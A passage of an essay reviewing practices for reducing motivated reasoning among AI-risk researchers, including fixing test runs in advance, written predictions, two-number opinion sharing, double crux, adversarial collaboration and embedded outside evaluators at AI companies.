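A commenter in *Seq Rerun Leave a Line of Retreat* correctly objected that imagining a different reality isn't much of an argument, but Yudkowsky doesn't offer it as one. He says that a frightening claim may well be false and that one should still count the evidence exactly. A bigger worry is his assurance that picturing a feared world does no harm if that world isn't real. If Byrnes is right that anxiety can hold people's attention on bad outcomes, an anxious person who plans in detail for a catastrophe may come to think it more likely. She might do better to plan for losing her job or her theory than for the end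 of the world. No one has tested the practice in a trial.

Herd also advises people to notice their aversion to an argument. He sometimes finds that he doesn't want to engage with one, and can often trace this to how he feels about the people who make it, or to how much he would have to rethink if it were sound. He then knows which argument to go back to. He admits that this takes time and that he can't know how often he misses a bias. He also thinks people change their minds when it feels safe to do so, so he treats good manners as part of good reasoning. A critic who mocks the company researcher's plan makes it harder for her to abandon it.

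Herd calls all these suggestions speculative. He says he has become a lot less confident about complex questions since he began, and he warns that his article could make readers who are already modest underconfident.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

People can stop looking for evidence when they like the answer, or keep looking because they dislike it. Yudkowsky calls these motivated stopping and motivated continuation. People can start to correct for this by noticing which of the two they are about to do and asking whether they would do the same if the current answer were the opposite.

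Continuing to test after an unwelcome result is easy to mistake for thoroughness. Suppose a noisy safety test fails a model 80% of the time. A team that accepts the first failure will usually get the right answer, but one that finds a reason to rerun the test after each failure, up to five runs in all, has a 67% chance of seeing at least one pass (1 − 0.8⁵). Each rerun may have a respectable reason, such as a bug in a script. A pessimist can likewise keep rerunning a test that a model usually passes until it fails.

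It is hard for researchers to notice at the time that they are stopping because they like a result or continuing because they dislike it. A team could also prevent this in experiments by fixing the number of runs in advance and reporting them all. This is harder to apply to thinking, because nobody counts how often they go over an argument, but a researcher could decide to spend as long on objections to a result she likes as she would if she disliked it. Noticing one's own stopping and continuing hasn't been tested in a trial either.

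### Assumptions and predictions on paper

After watching alignment researchers assign 70% probability to one false assumption after another, Raemon suggested several habits in *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and “Cope”*. One is to list the assumptions one's research rests on, ask what one would do if the main ones were false, and grieve for those that turn out to be illusions. Another is to list everything that has to go right before the research could help prevent a catastrophe. These lists make it harder to add a convenient assumption without noticing. Raemon is also more hopeful about researchers who learn from mentors with different views.

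He is also trying to get better at predicting results in his own work that would change his plans. A usable prediction needs a date, a probability and a result that a colleague could check. The company researcher might write, "I think there is a 70% chance that, by 1 March, the training method that halved deception in our small model will halve it in a model ten times as large."

A record like this takes a long time to become informative. If she is well calibrated, five or fewer of ten predictions made at 70% will come true about 15% of the time, so a poor score on ten could easily be bad luck. With 40 predictions, the chance of half or fewer coming true is below 1%, but making that many takes a year and a half at one a fortnight.

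The skill may not carry over to the questions that matter, either. Raemon became well calibrated at a training game within a couple of hours, but was still miscalibrated when he began predicting things he cared about. That is one person's experience, and it fits poorly with the training experiments, in which people improved on unfamiliar kinds of problem. The difference could be that he cared about the answers. He says he doesn't yet have a result that clearly shows his approach helps. His puzzle sessions, which involved alignment researchers, revealed overconfidence but didn't test a way to reduce it.

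Herd suggests stating a probability as a range, such as 10–30%, so that listeners can see how rough it is. People tend to drop the range when they repeat a forecast. For example, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gave a spread of dates for the automation of coding, but others often quote it as "mid-2028".

Herd notes that a range such as "two to four years" can mean either that someone has studied the matter thoroughly and found it unpredictable, or that she is guessing about something she could look up. A wide range also lets a motivated speaker choose which end to cite. An executive who puts the risk at 5–60% can mention the 5% when he wants to launch a model and the 60% when he wants money for safety research. This is harder if he also has to give the single number he would bet on. Nobody seems to have tested whether ranges make people less biased.

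### Counting an opinion once

People in a group can become overconfident even if each of them treats the others' opinions sensibly. Suppose three researchers start at even odds on whether a method will work. Nadia has evidence that multiplies the odds by 4, so her credence is 80%. Omar has separate evidence that multiplies them by 2, and after taking Nadia's view into account he reaches odds of 8 and says "89%". Priya has no evidence, but she respects them both. If she treats 80% and 89% as two independent opinions, she multiplies 4 by 8, gets odds of 32 and says "97%". Someone who then combines all three opinions in the same way gets 4 × 8 × 32 = 1,024, or 99.9%, although the group's evidence still supports only 89%.

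Priya counted Nadia's evidence twice, and the last listener counted it four times. Nobody in the example wanted the method to work. If Nadia had wanted it to work, and part of her 80% came from that wish, the others would have counted the effect of that wish more than once, along with her evidence.

Herd describes a remedy in which people give two numbers, their own view and an "all things considered" view that allows for other people's. Omar would say "67% on my own evidence, 89% with Nadia's". Priya would multiply odds of 4 by 2, stop at 89%, and report 50% as her own view. Anyone who combined only the three people's own views would also get 89%.

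Careful thinkers sometimes use the two-number remedy, but Herd sees few people doing so. It is difficult to do well because people can't fully undo the influence of those they respect, and two researchers who formed their "own" views from the same essay don't have independent evidence. Herd also cites an experiment by Lorenz and colleagues (2011) in which letting people see each other's guesses made the guesses worse. The result supports the diagnosis and suggests that a team should collect everyone's number before discussion. The experiment didn't test the two-number remedy, which has had no trial.

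### Looking for the crux

Two people can argue about AI for years over points that neither of them relies on. The Center for Applied Rationality, a non-profit, runs workshops that teach double crux, a technique meant to prevent this. Each person looks for a claim that would change her mind about the main question if she changed her mind about the claim. They compare claims until they find one that would do this for both of them, and then investigate it together.

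The company researcher and her counterpart might agree that their disagreement depends on whether weaker models can go on supervising stronger ones as the gap between them widens. She would give up her plan if supervision broke down at a modest gap, and he would take the plan seriously if it held at a large one. They could then design an experiment to test this. After seeing the result, a motivated person can still avoid changing his mind by deciding that the claim hadn't been so important to him. Writing down beforehand how much each result would change his mind makes this more embarrassing. There doesn't seem to have been a controlled trial of double crux.

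In adversarial collaboration, opponents go further and carry out a whole study together. Kahneman and Klein's paper on intuition is a successful example, though they could draw on decades of research into other professions.

The Forecasting Research Institute tried adversarial collaboration in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), with 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group, all experts in the field, gave a median probability of 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. The participants worked together to find questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most.

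Neither group moved substantially towards the other. Even one of the best questions they found would be expected to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap. The two groups' odds differed by a factor of about 200, so bringing one group to the other's view would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 200.

This study is the closest thing to a trial of a debiasing practice on people who study AI risk, and the result is disappointing, since the two sides stayed apart. That doesn't show that either side was reasoning from its wishes, because people with honest but very different priors would also have stayed apart, as Little's proof implies. The study also had no control group to show what the participants would have thought without the discussions. The two sides were much closer on a broader question. Asked how likely AI is to have severe negative effects on humanity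 within the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a median of 30% and the concerned group 40%. Much of their disagreement therefore seems to be about how soon things could go badly wrong, and in what way.

### Evaluators from outside

Outside evaluation gives the judgment to someone with a different stake, so unlike the practices described so far, it doesn't depend on people being willing to examine themselves. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then pledged that his company would do the same.

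Evaluators embedded in an AI company could correct for its choice of what to test, which outsiders who only read its reports can't do. They might see the tests that staff abandoned as well as the ones staff published. If a researcher at the company reported that her method had halved deception, the evaluators could ask how many methods she had tried and pick the next test themselves. But if they can see only what staff choose to show them, they will have little advantage over readers of the published report.

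An embedded evaluator also needs to be independent, and the experiments on auditors and advisers suggest that this is hard to arrange, even with a flat fee. She will have lunch with the people whose work she judges, and may hope to work for them one day. If a safety charity chose her instead, she might be biased in the other direction. A company could invite two evaluators, one from each side, and have them write down their judgments separately before discussing them.

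No trial has yet compared the judgments of embedded evaluators with those of staff or outsiders. Researchers could plant faults in some models, then give transcripts from all the models to staff, embedded evaluators and outside specialists. Each group would judge how safe the models were without knowing which had faults. Because the researchers would know, they could see who was too lenient and who was too harsh. They could repeat the test a year later to see whether the embedded evaluators' judgments had moved closer to those of the staff.
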